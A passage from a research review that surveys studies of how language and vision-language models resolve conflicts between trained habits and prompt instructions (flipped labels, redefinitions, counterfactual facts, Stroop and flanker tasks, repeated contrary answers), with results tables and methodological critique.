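| All three activations from the same item | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
| Activation for "big" from another item | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

The second patch lowers the familiar answer further than the first, but it worsens the stipulated answer's margin over the familiar one because the stipulated answer falls even more. Tracking only the familiar answer would have made the second patch look more successful. Weakening a trained disposition is therefore not enough to produce an override if the intervention also removes support for the task.

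This is less surprising than it may sound, because the other item usually had a different target, so the patch may simply have erased "big" from the prompt. Wang notes that a stricter test would take the activation from another item with the same target. The experiment also covers only antonym items with positive interference, so it cannot explain why stronger associations interfere more in the other three families.

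### Labels with reversed meanings

Earlier experiments used examples instead of definitions to reverse the meanings of words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples of each category with the labels swapped, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the swap would keep its usual accuracy, and one that adopted it completely would score close to zero.

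When every label in the prompt's examples was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the correct labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so the model mostly followed the examples. The accuracy of small models changed little. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges with scale, even though larger models presumably have stronger associations to overcome.

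They also used neutral labels such as "foo" and "bar", which have no prior connection with the task. This helps distinguish a strong disposition from a weak response to the cue. With neutral labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the equivalent PaLM, so tuning had improved its ability to learn labels from examples. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the labels' usual meanings or the models' reliance on them, rather than weakened their ability to learn from examples.

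Instruction tuning weakens models' ability to follow flipped labels, possibly because the labels in its training data nearly always have their usual meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) tested training in which arbitrary symbols replace the natural labels. This restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although the new training data contained none.

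These results seem to conflict with Wang's, in which instruction tuning reduced interference in the three larger pairs of models. But instruction tuning teaches models to act on explicit statements such as a definition, whereas a model has to infer a flipped label from examples. Davidson and colleagues found that models use largely different attention heads for instructions and examples, which makes it more plausible that instruction tuning affects the two cases differently.

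Flipped labels affect more recent small models, unlike earlier ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. After eight flipped examples, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B followed the flip in about 52% of its answers on two sets of film reviews. One flipped example lowered its accuracy on these tasks by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. Repeating the cue therefore made the model override the labels' familiar meanings more often, as the theory predicts.

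Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that small models cannot override the meaning of labels, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible when the two differ, so it would be zero for any model. The 52% is more informative but ambiguous. It could come from a near tie between the two labels on every review, from confident answers that happened to split evenly, or from guessing. The prompts also told the model to classify the sentiment of each review, which contradicts the flipped examples, so two task cues were competing with each other as well as with the disposition.

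### When later text undoes a definition

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested how easily one further sentence in a prompt could disrupt a definition given there. They formed 870 ordered pairs from 30 common words and used a single model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B. For example, a prompt might tell the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then ask it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all the pairs, such an instruction raised the probability of the instructed word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

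The researchers then inserted a sentence between the instruction and the question, without saying that it had anything to do with either. The effect depended on how the sentence used the two words:

| Inserted sentence | Illustration | Effect on the instructed completion, "letter" |
|---|---|---|
| "Letter" where "mouse" belongs | The letter eats crumbs. | Almost none |
| "Letter" in its ordinary sense | She posted the letter. | Weakened, but still preferred |
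| "Mouse" in its ordinary sense | The mouse eats crumbs. | Reversed in favour of "mouse" |
| "Mouse" where "letter" belongs | She posted the mouse. | Reversed in favour of "mouse" |

Without a redefinition, the same sentences had little effect on the completions, so the reversal came from the combination of instruction and sentence. The third case matters most for ordinary documents, because a normal use of a word was enough to cancel an explicit instruction. The same problem could arise in a contract that defines a term on its first page and then uses related words in their usual senses, though nobody has tested this with long documents.

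The measure is indirect because the instruction covers how to read "letter", while the test checks whether the model writes "letter" when referring to a mouse. A model could interpret the word as instructed and still reasonably write "mouse". Words also tend to become more likely once they have appeared in a prompt, and Goworek and Dubossarsky could not rule out that this contributes to the reversals. Their results show that an override can be fragile, but not why. Longer runs of contrary examples create a related conflict between an instruction and a repeated pattern.

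### False statements about known facts

A prompt can also contradict a fact that the model would otherwise state correctly. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", using only facts that the model completed correctly without the contradiction. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, gave the stipulated answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases. Pythia-6.9B, almost sixty times larger, did so in about 70%.

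Here the larger model followed the prompt less often, the reverse of the flipped-label result. This may be because the tasks demand different things. To follow swapped labels, a model must infer a rule, which small models do poorly, whereas the iPhone prompt only requires it to repeat a word it has just seen. GPT-2's 96% is therefore weak evidence that it understood "Redefine". If copying is easy for both models, the main remaining difference is how firmly each has learned the facts.

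The true answer was also more common when it was similar in meaning to the stipulated one. Pythia gave the true answer in almost 45% of cases where the two were most alike. Similar answers may compete more closely, but similarity in meaning does not measure how strongly the model favours each answer, so this result does not test the prediction that conflict peaks when the model favours the two about equally.

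Ortu and colleagues also looked for the components that favoured the true answer. Two of GPT-2's 144 attention heads accounted for about 70% of the push toward it. Both attended mainly to the stipulated answer and worked by lowering its score, not by raising the true answer's score. When the researchers multiplied this attention by five, the true answer won in 50% of cases instead of 4%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised the figure from 30% to 50%. Earlier research had found that the two GPT-2 heads suppress copying in general, so the known fact appears to benefit from a mechanism that reduces repetition of any words from the prompt. As in Wang's patching experiment, the outcome depends heavily on how much support the stipulated answer keeps.

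Researchers had distinguished "memory heads", which promote what the model learned in training, from "context heads", which promote what the prompt contains. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, later found that highly influential heads do both at once. Removing a head to weaken the learned answer may therefore also weaken the one the prompt stipulates.

*Forbidden Facts* tested Llama 2 on prompts that require it to withhold a known fact rather than replace it. In one prompt, the model must say which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in without using the word "California". A comparison prompt forbids an irrelevant word such as "Florida", so both prompts contain a prohibition but only the first conflicts with the correct answer. The odds of the correct answer were more than a thousand times lower when it was forbidden than when a wrong answer was.

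The workshop abstract of *Forbidden Facts* reports that 41 components are sufficient for this suppression. The full version lowers the number to 35, of which 28 are attention heads. The ten most important heads placed about 20% of their attention on the forbidden word on average, compared with less than 1% for the remaining heads. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 needed 36 and 34 components, so the number hardly changed with model size. The researchers could not fully work out how even one of these heads selected the word to suppress.

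### How the effect depends on the task

A passage that contradicts a model's knowledge can be the right source for one task and a distraction in another. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) held the facts constant and varied what the model had to do with them. They identified questions on which a model consistently endorsed one answer and rejected the alternative. They paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, a model may answer that boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction attributes the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

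The scores for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B show how much the task matters:

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage alone | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Answer from memory alone | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

The copying scores measure word overlap with an acceptable sentence, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. Contradictions did not lower the copying scores, which suggests that the altered passages were not simply harder to read.

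Only the second task sets a trained disposition against what the task requires. The model has to report what the passage contains even though its weights favour another answer, and accuracy fell by 46 points when the passage was implausible. In the third task, the disposition favours the correct answer and the passage is the distraction, like the outer letters in the flanker task. A model that relied more on what it learned in training would do better on the third task and worse on the second.

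Newer and larger models have the same difficulty. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% with one that contradicted it implausibly. When it had to answer from the passage, an implausible contradiction lowered its score by about 31 points. Sun and colleagues call this the largest such drop among their models, but their figures for Qwen2.5-14B show a larger one.

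On the memory task, all six models were better at disregarding implausible passages than plausible ones. All six also scored higher with implausible contradictions on a task that gave them an agreeing and a contradictory passage together and required them to report both answers. The effect of plausibility varied in direction when models had to answer from a single passage. Qwen2.5-14B did much worse with implausible passages than with plausible ones, whereas Mistral-7B did somewhat better (38.2% against 28.5%).

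Strengthening the passage helped models answer from it but hurt their answers from memory. When the researchers added an explanation of why the contradictory answer was right, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the passage task and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the memory task. Repeating the passage to about the same length also helped models answer from it, and it reduced accuracy on the memory task less. This fits the idea that repetition strengthens the response the text supports, but the researchers repeated only the passage, not the instruction to rely on it.

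A smaller experiment varied the instruction from "Try to answer" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The firmest wording raised Mistral-7B's average score from 46.5 under neutral wording to 49.5, but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8. On the memory task, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 55.1% with an agreeing passage and from 15.3% to 23.1% with a plausible contradiction. The gap between the two conditions stayed at 31 to 32 points, so the firmer instruction improved performance without reducing interference.

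The same experiment also casts some doubt on the results for the passage task, though the memory results are more secure. Under neutral wording, Mistral-7B scored 44.8% with agreeing passages and 57.5% with plausible contradictions, the reverse of the order in the main experiment (65.3% and 28.5%). Sun and colleagues write that the relative patterns held across wordings, but their figures for this task do not support that.

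The conflict also affects models that grade other models' answers. A grader has to compare a response with a reference answer even if the response contradicts facts the model learned in training. On 50 responses, Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators and 0.90 between the humans. In one case, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The response agreed, but it also repeated the passage's advice to apply motor oil to the tooth. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Most people would want a warning about the motor oil, but the grader's task was only to check the response against the reference.

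## Habitual responses against an instructed task

Many models now accept images as well as text, so they can take nearly the same Stroop test as people. This test reproduces the original conflict more closely than redefining a word does, because models, like people, have had far more practice at reading than at naming colours, and naming a colour is an ordinary task.

### Naming colours in long lists

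Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave images of word lists to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked the models either to read the words or to name their colours. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2026. According to Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, the lists had between 1 and 40 items and came in five kinds: colour words in matching colours, colour words in mismatched colours, a mixture of the two, office words unrelated to colour, and strings of Xs.

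Both models did well on short lists, but their accuracy on incongruent lists fell sharply as the lists grew. The journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test* (EurekAlert!), gives GPT-4o's accuracy as 91% with 5 words, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* adds that GPT-4o scored 22% and Claude 76% with 20 words. Claude fell to 24% with 40 words. People stay at about 95% even in tests that last up to an hour. In mixed lists, the models' accuracy on the incongruent words dropped to almost zero. Dolan gives lower figures for the incongruent lists (1% for GPT-4o at 20 and 40 words, and 10% for Claude at 40), but these may belong to the mixed lists.

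The models still read the words and named the colours of the X strings almost perfectly. Accuracy on congruent lists stayed high, though heise's *Stroop effect* reports a dip at 40 words. High congruent accuracy is weak evidence that the models followed the instruction, because a model that ignores it and reads every word also gets every congruent item right.

A model guessing among five colours would be right 20% of the time, so near-zero accuracy means that the model was consistently giving some other answer, presumably the word. In a conference abstract from March 2025, Patel and colleagues described accuracy as falling "toward chance levels", which would suggest guessing. The published abstract describes a near-total collapse, which suggests that the model was reading the words. A model that reads every word shows severe interference but, by the measure $p(1-p)$, hardly any response conflict.

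GPT-4o's 57% at ten words is harder to interpret. The model might have mixed colours and words within each list, which would suggest competition on every item. Or it might have named the colours throughout some lists and read the words throughout others, which would suggest that it sometimes did not follow the instruction at all. A longer list also requires a longer answer. Once a model has given a few words instead of their colours, those errors are in its context and may lead to more. Showing 40 words but asking for the colour of only one would separate the effect of the number of words shown from the effect of the answer's length.

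The published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, also concludes that the models failed to "up-regulate control adaptively under rising interference". A fall in accuracy with list length is weak evidence for this, because longer lists also give the model more items to track and more text to write. The theory predicts, more specifically, that interference shrinks after an incongruent item. Mixed lists allow a test of this in principle, but when accuracy is near zero there is almost no variation to compare.

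The models did better on incongruent words when the whole list was incongruent than when it also contained congruent words. This resembles human adaptation, in which people show less interference when incongruent items are common. But a congruent word has the same correct answer for reading and colour naming, so the models may have done worse on mixed lists because the task was less clear.

In September 2025, the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements. These models are more than a year old, so the results may not hold for their successors.

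GPT-5 could also do the task flawlessly in its thinking mode by writing and running code. Patel told Dolan that this defeats the purpose of the test, much as people can cheat by blurring their vision. His objection is reasonable if the test is meant to show whether a model can suppress reading, since a program that measures pixel colour doesn't read the word at all. For someone who only needs the right colours, the code is a good way to override the habit.

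### Single words and larger models

GPT-4o does much better with one word at a time. In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 108 vision-language models a Stroop task and two flanker tasks, one with letters and one with numbers. Each image contained a single problem with two possible answers. GPT-4o resolved the conflict in these standard tasks. So did the largest models in general, which had around 100 billion parameters and performed at ceiling on both congruent and incongruent items. Most models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters scored near 100% on congruent items but below chance on incongruent ones.

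Luo and colleagues also tested the component skills separately. Models had to name the colour of a square, read a word, or do either with a neutral word, such as "car", shown in colour. The researchers call the overall accuracy of 85.33% at or near ceiling, which is generous because it leaves room for a fair number of perceptual errors. But poor colour vision alone would push accuracy on a two-way choice towards 50%, not below it, so the mid-sized models must have been favouring the distractor.

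All three tasks produced interference, which was more consistent across models in the two flanker tasks (t-statistics of about 17 and 18) than in the Stroop task (about 9). Models have no long-practised habit of favouring the outer letters over the middle one, so interference can arise simply from difficulty selecting the right part of an image. Some of the interference in the Stroop task may have the same cause.

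The conflict reappeared in the largest models on harder "squared" versions. In Stroop Squared, the model has to choose the option whose meaning matches the colour of the target. If the target is the word RED in blue, the right option is the word BLUE, whatever colour it appears in. The model therefore has to ignore the target's meaning and the options' colours. Large models did fairly well when the target and options were all congruent but fell below chance when both were incongruent. No model scored near ceiling in both conditions.

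Luo and colleagues conclude that some form of human-like executive control has emerged in these models. They compare model size to the time a person has to process an item, since people also resolve conflict better when they have longer. The analogy is loose because giving a person more time changes nothing else about them, whereas a larger model usually differs in its training as well as its size. Bigger models do override the word more often, but the results don't show whether this is due to stronger control or better colour perception.

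### The same conflicts in text

Text versions of these tasks don't require vision. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, many more than the ten tested by de Langis and colleagues (2026), and compared the results on each task with published human data. In its Stroop task, a written label gives the colour, and the model must report the label and ignore the word.

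| | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on congruent trials | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy on incongruent trials | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Incongruent trials answered with the word | 37.6% | 4.2% |

The last row is the most useful because it separates interference from general confusion. On incongruent trials, the models gave the word in about 84% of their errors, compared with 56% for humans. Models in every family answered with the word more often than people did.

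In a text version of the Stroop task, however, both the word and the colour label are text, so reading no longer has an advantage over colour vision. The model has to choose the right one of two written colours, which makes the task more like a flanker task than the original. The high error rate is therefore weak evidence that a trained reading habit overpowers the instruction. No humans took the text version, so the change of format could explain part of the gap between models and people.

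Larger models did much better. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by 4 percentage points more than it did in humans (95% interval, −3 to 14), and only three had more interference than humans by this measure. The nine models gave the distracting word 9 points more often than humans on average, and this excess appeared in four of them. But a statistical model of the whole panel showed no reliable relation between size and interference, so the evidence for an advantage of large models is only suggestive.

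The flanker task shows how poor performance can hide interference. The model sees a row of arrows typed as text and has to give the direction of the middle one. Conflict raised errors by 12.5 points in models and 5.9 in humans, a difference that was not statistically reliable. But only 18 of the 54 models beat chance on the congruent trials, where every arrow points the same way, and a model that guesses in both conditions shows no measurable interference. Among the 18 that beat chance, conflict raised errors by about 38 points.

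In the third task, go/no-go, the model writes PRESS for one colour and WITHHOLD for any other. Models wrongly wrote PRESS on 25% of the trials that called for withholding, while humans wrongly pressed on 21%, and the difference was not reliable. The nine largest models never made this error, but that is weak evidence of self-control. People make the error partly because they have to respond fast and are already prepared to press, whereas the text version has no time limit and involves no physical movement.

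If the three tasks measured a common ability, scores on some of them should help predict scores on the others. Hou and colleagues tested this for all their groups of tasks, including cognitive control. Knowing a model's scores on the other tasks in a group reduced prediction error by only 3%, with an interval that included zero, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. These results leave open whether language models have such an ability, but they make it risky to treat a failure on the Stroop task as a measure of general executive control.

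### How the question is worded

The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the choice of model. For *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made 100 images by writing each of ten colour words in each of ten colours. They first asked six models, "What color is the word in this image?" On the 90 images where the ink colour didn't match the word, Kosmos-2, a small Microsoft model, never reported the ink colour, while InstructBLIP reported it 29% of the time and LLaVA 54%. The question is ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge, because someone could reasonably take it to mean the colour that the word names. Some of the responses that didn't give the ink colour may therefore reflect that reading rather than a failure to override a habit.

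They then tried nine clearer prompts on Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B. The images were the same each time, but accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%:

| Main part of the prompt | Ink colour reported |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image." | 88% |
| "What is the ink color of the text in the image?" | 58% |
| "name the color of the ink, not the written word" | 45% |
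| "State the ink color of the letters." | 37% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

Teker and colleagues attribute the best results to clear, narrowly targeted instructions, but "Ink color only" scored lowest and is about as narrow as an instruction can be. A longer prompt that told the model to ignore the written word scored only 31%. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word may draw attention to it. That fits some of the results, but "State the ink color of the letters" scored only 37% without mentioning a word to ignore.

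The three most successful prompts all refer to the picture and avoid calling its contents text or a word, which might steer the model towards looking rather than reading. This is only a guess, based on nine prompts and one model. The theory predicts that a more salient cue produces more override, but explicitness, at least, did not predict how these prompts ranked.

The study also tested CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP does not follow instructions, so its results cannot show an override, but they can show how strongly an image model represents words and colours. When Teker and colleagues gave it ten captions such as "The text is written in red color", it chose the right colour for 20% of the incongruent images. When the captions were about which word appeared, it was right 98% of the time.

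CLIP's answers matched the ink colour more often as the words became harder to read, rising from 12% of incongruent images at high contrast to 32% at low contrast and 100% once the letters had blended into the background. Replacing colour words with scrambled letters also raised the figure, to 78%. When the researchers wrote the nonsense word "zarp" in each colour and added it to the possible answers, CLIP selected it every time. CLIP therefore seems to select any caption that contains the text in the image, whether or not that text names a colour, which is a cruder process than competition between word and colour.

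Teker and colleagues then edited CLIP's internal representation of each image. Replacing one word's pattern with another's moved the representation closer to the new word's caption in every case, while the same operation on ink colours worked in only 37% of cases. The word patterns were about twice as large as the colour patterns, which were much alike. The size difference resembles that in the 1990 Stroop network, where the word pathway had the larger weights. The network's difference came from a known amount of practice, but nobody has measured how much practice CLIP had with each feature.

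### Asking for something other than the usual answer

Colour naming is only one way to set an instruction against a habit. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave models the same question with two different instructions. The standard instruction asked for the correct answer. The non-standard one asked for a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, the opposite sentiment of a text, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They measured how often a model gave the usual answer anyway, counting only questions that it had answered correctly under the standard instruction:

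$$\text{failure rate} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ is the model's answer under the standard instruction, and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ is its answer under the non-standard one. Without the condition, a model that could not solve the problem would appear to have obeyed the request for a wrong answer.

The models were five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The failure rates below are for one dataset from each task, averaged over three wordings of the instruction:

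| Parameters | Choose a wrong option (reading test) | Give the opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Double the answer (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 9% | 18% |

The smallest models almost always gave the correct option when instructed to give a wrong one. The largest model almost never did, even though it was the best at finding the correct option. It must have had a strong tendency to give the correct option and overridden it, as the larger models did with flipped labels.

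The 9-billion-parameter model had a failure rate of 25% on the reading test, the same as choosing at random among four options. Its 50% failure rate on film reviews need not indicate guessing, because results varied widely between wordings, with a standard deviation of 37 points. On a set of financial news sentences, the standard deviation for the same model was 47 points. At this size, a small change in the instruction could determine whether the model mostly followed it or mostly ignored it.

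The arithmetic results are the least reliable. The two smallest models solved fewer than 10% of the 180 problems under the standard instruction, so their failure rates are based on fewer than twenty problems. A low failure rate also doesn't mean that a model doubled the answer, because any number other than the original answer counts as a success. The rise to 18% in the largest model, which sometimes gave the original answer without doubling it, is better supported because that model solved 97% of the problems under the standard instruction.

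Because the input stays the same, the study shows that small models fail for some reason other than not knowing the answer. It cannot show whether the habit is strong or the response to unusual instructions is weak. The researchers also switched off the models' written reasoning, so a model had to find the usual answer and change it without writing out any steps. The study lacks a neutral condition, which could be a similar transformation where no answer is habitual, such as asking for the second of two arbitrary symbols.

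### The case for an architectural deficit

Patel and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their long lists. They argue that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, are "fundamentally limited in their capacity for conflict resolution". Patel told Dolan that an instruction can make a transformer give more weight to colours, but that this is only a soft constraint on reading. Human executive control, he said, can impose a rule from the outset and inhibit the habitual response.

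The 1990 Stroop network is a problem for this argument because it reproduces the main human results even though its task-demand units also impose only a soft constraint. Soft constraints can therefore be enough, at least for single items. However, the network has dedicated units for each task, which a transformer lacks, and it does not explain how a person keeps those units active through a long list.

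Poor colour perception is a weak explanation for the collapse, because the models could name the colours of X strings in order, even in long lists. An image model may still lose some colour information when a readable word is present, as CLIP seems to, and no instruction to the language model could recover what was lost. But such a loss cannot fully explain the collapse in Qwen2-VL, which reported 97% of the colours when the researchers found the right wording.

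A model might also lose track of its position in a long list. Even small transformers trained for a task can have this difficulty. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) describes an experiment with the n-back task, in which the model decides whether the current letter matches the one $N$ positions earlier. Accuracy fell as $N$ increased and was higher where the model attended more to the correct earlier position.

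Hou and colleagues found a similar weakness in much larger models. In their 2-back task, models reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for humans. The excess was still 35 points in models with at least 27 billion parameters, whose Stroop interference was close to the human level. Difficulty with positions is therefore at least partly separate from difficulty with conflict.

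The results for the X strings are also evidence against a simple loss of position, since the strings require the same tracking. But a model might keep its place in a list of words by reading them, which would activate the responses it has to avoid. The coloured office words are the best check on this, because the model has to track them without any competing colour name. According to heise, accuracy stayed perfect only for the X strings, so ordinary words may also have reduced accuracy. The drop for office words shows how much of the collapse comes from reading in general, and only the further drop for incongruent colour words is evidence of response conflict.

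An ambiguous prompt alone cannot explain why GPT-4o did well on short lists and badly on long ones. But an instruction that is just strong enough for a short list may fail on a long one, and Qwen2-VL's results show how much wording can matter. Testing the 40-word lists with several different instructions would show whether the collapse comes from the model or from a particular prompt.

The results from larger models are the strongest evidence against a fundamental limit. In Luo and colleagues' tests, large transformers reached ceiling on single Stroop items, and the largest Qwen3.5 model reliably chose wrong options on request. Smaller transformers failed at both, so the architecture alone cannot explain the difference. Long lists and the squared tasks remain difficult, but the level of demand at which models fail seems to rise as they improve.

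Patel accepts part of this. He told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, but would be learning a task-specific skill, not a general form of control. This claim is narrower than the one in the abstract and easier to test. Researchers could train a model to name the colours of incongruent words in long lists, then see whether it also gets better at a conflict with different content, such as reporting the opposite sentiment for a long series of reviews. If the improvement carried over, the training would have produced something more general than a Stroop skill.

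## An instruction against a repeated pattern

In a long Stroop list, a model's early errors stay in its context and may lead to more errors. Camassa and Shiller created this situation deliberately by giving models an instruction and inserting a run of earlier answers that broke it. They then recorded whether the next answer followed the instruction or the pattern.

Here, both demands come from the prompt. The instruction sets the task, while the inserted answers trigger the model's trained tendency to continue patterns. Researchers can gradually strengthen the pull toward the pattern by adding more answers, whereas strengthening the association between "doctor" and "hospital" would require retraining the model.

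### The design

Each conversation begins with an instruction and a factual question. In the simplest condition, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". The conversation continues with $N$ questions, each answered "EU". The researchers wrote these answers and presented them as the model's own. The user then asks a new question, and the model writes its own answer.

$N$ took twelve values between 1 and 50, spaced more closely at the low end. In each condition, each of the 13 models completed 35 conversations at each value, for a total of 420 trials. The models always produced their most likely next token.

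In the five fixed-output conditions, the instruction and the pattern each use a set word or sentence. "USA" competes with "EU", "I love being helpful" with "I hate being helpful", and "The earth is round" with "The earth is flat". Both sentence pairs also appear with the roles reversed.

The eight task-based conditions require a full response. The instruction might be to translate each question into Russian when the earlier answers are in French, to write JavaScript when they are in Python, or to sound casual when they sound academic. In the remaining pair, the model has to express either a liking or a dislike for being helpful as part of its answers. Each pair is also tested in both directions.

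### How long the instruction lasts

The table gives the share of conversations in which each model followed the instruction, averaged over all values of $N$. The crossover is the smallest $N$ at which the model followed the instruction in 50% or less of conversations.

| Model | Fixed-output average | Crossover | Task-based average | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none | 70% | 22 |
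| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
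| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Mean | 27% | | 43% | |

The averages depend on which values of $N$ they include. Half of the twelve values are 8 or lower, so a model that always followed the instruction up to $N = 8$ and never above it would score 50%.

In Camassa and Shiller's table, four models in the fixed-output conditions crossed over after one inserted answer, and nine had done so by the third. They describe the results more favourably in their text, writing that nearly all the models followed the instruction at high rates after one answer and that six of the 13 were still above 50% after three.

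A model can cross over late without having a high average. In the task-based conditions, GPT-5.2 crossed over much later than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a lower average, so it must have stayed only slightly above 50% for most of the range. It may have followed some instructions throughout and stopped following others early, in which case the average curve would not describe any single task.

A crossover also doesn't show that the two responses were about equally likely. Since the models always gave their most likely token, a rate of 50% could mean that they confidently gave one response on half the questions and the other on the rest. The researchers also ran six models with random sampling, where the rate estimates the average of $p$, the probability of the instructed response. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in the fixed-output conditions, the rate was 3%, so the pattern interfered severely. But the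 model's average response conflict, measured by $p(1-p)$, could be no higher than about 0.03, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

Larger models were generally better at choosing a wrong option on request and at resolving single Stroop items, but they were not clearly better at resisting a repeated pattern. Qwen3 235B did worse than Qwen3 30B in both the fixed-output and task-based conditions, and Gemma-3 27B did worse than Gemma-3 12B in the fixed-output conditions. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on IFBench did not significantly predict how well models resisted the pattern. The correlation closest to significance was 0.55, between IFBench scores and the task-based average (p = 0.052), and 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relation in the other cases.

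Post-training mattered mostly when the pattern was short. Camassa and Shiller tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage. With one inserted answer, preference training raised the fixed-output rate from 43% to 85% and the task-based rate from 30% to 94%. By $N = 16$, the fixed-output rate was zero at every stage. Reinforcement learning brought no further improvement in either family, although it had greatly improved the IFBench score of the Olmo 3 reasoning model. Following precise instructions and following an instruction despite contrary examples may therefore be separate skills.

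The results for the two Llama models are the hardest to explain. Llama 3.3 still followed fixed-output instructions 95% of the time after 50 contrary answers. The researchers suggest that Meta's post-training may have put more weight on obeying the system prompt, or that the cause may be the chat format or the training data, but they did not test these explanations.

### Repetition, distance and the user's intent

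Adding answers to the conversation repeats the pattern, but it also moves the instruction further from the final question. The study has no control with the same number of neutral answers, which would separate the two effects.

*IHDec* (2026) reports a similar control for a different conflict, in which user messages contain constraints that contradict the system prompt. Models obeyed the system prompt less as the conversation went on. The decline was smaller when the researchers replaced the assistant's earlier answers with a filler sentence that only offered help. The content of the earlier answers therefore matters, not only their number.

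The order of instruction and pattern also seems to matter. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) describes tests in which a new instruction comes after about 20,000 tokens of contrary history. Models trained with six different methods followed the new instruction in 90% to 100% of the tests that required them to break a pattern. The models and material differ from Camassa and Shiller's, so the comparison is loose. A late instruction is also clearer, because it shows that the user wants a change.

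In Camassa and Shiller's conversations, by contrast, the user asks for "USA", receives "EU" up to 50 times and carries on without complaint. A person in the model's place might reasonably conclude that the user is happy with "EU". On this view, which fits Bayesian accounts of repeated examples, each answer is evidence about which task applies, so following the pattern is not always a mistake.

To test whether models were drawing the wrong conclusion from the earlier answers, the researchers told six of them that those answers were forced and that the forcing would end at some point. In the "USA" condition, this message raised the rate for five of the six, with the largest gains in Gemma-3 12B (14% to 54%) and Gemma-3 27B (8% to 35%). But the longer message also repeated the instruction, so the gain may come from a more salient task cue rather than from the explanation about forced answers.

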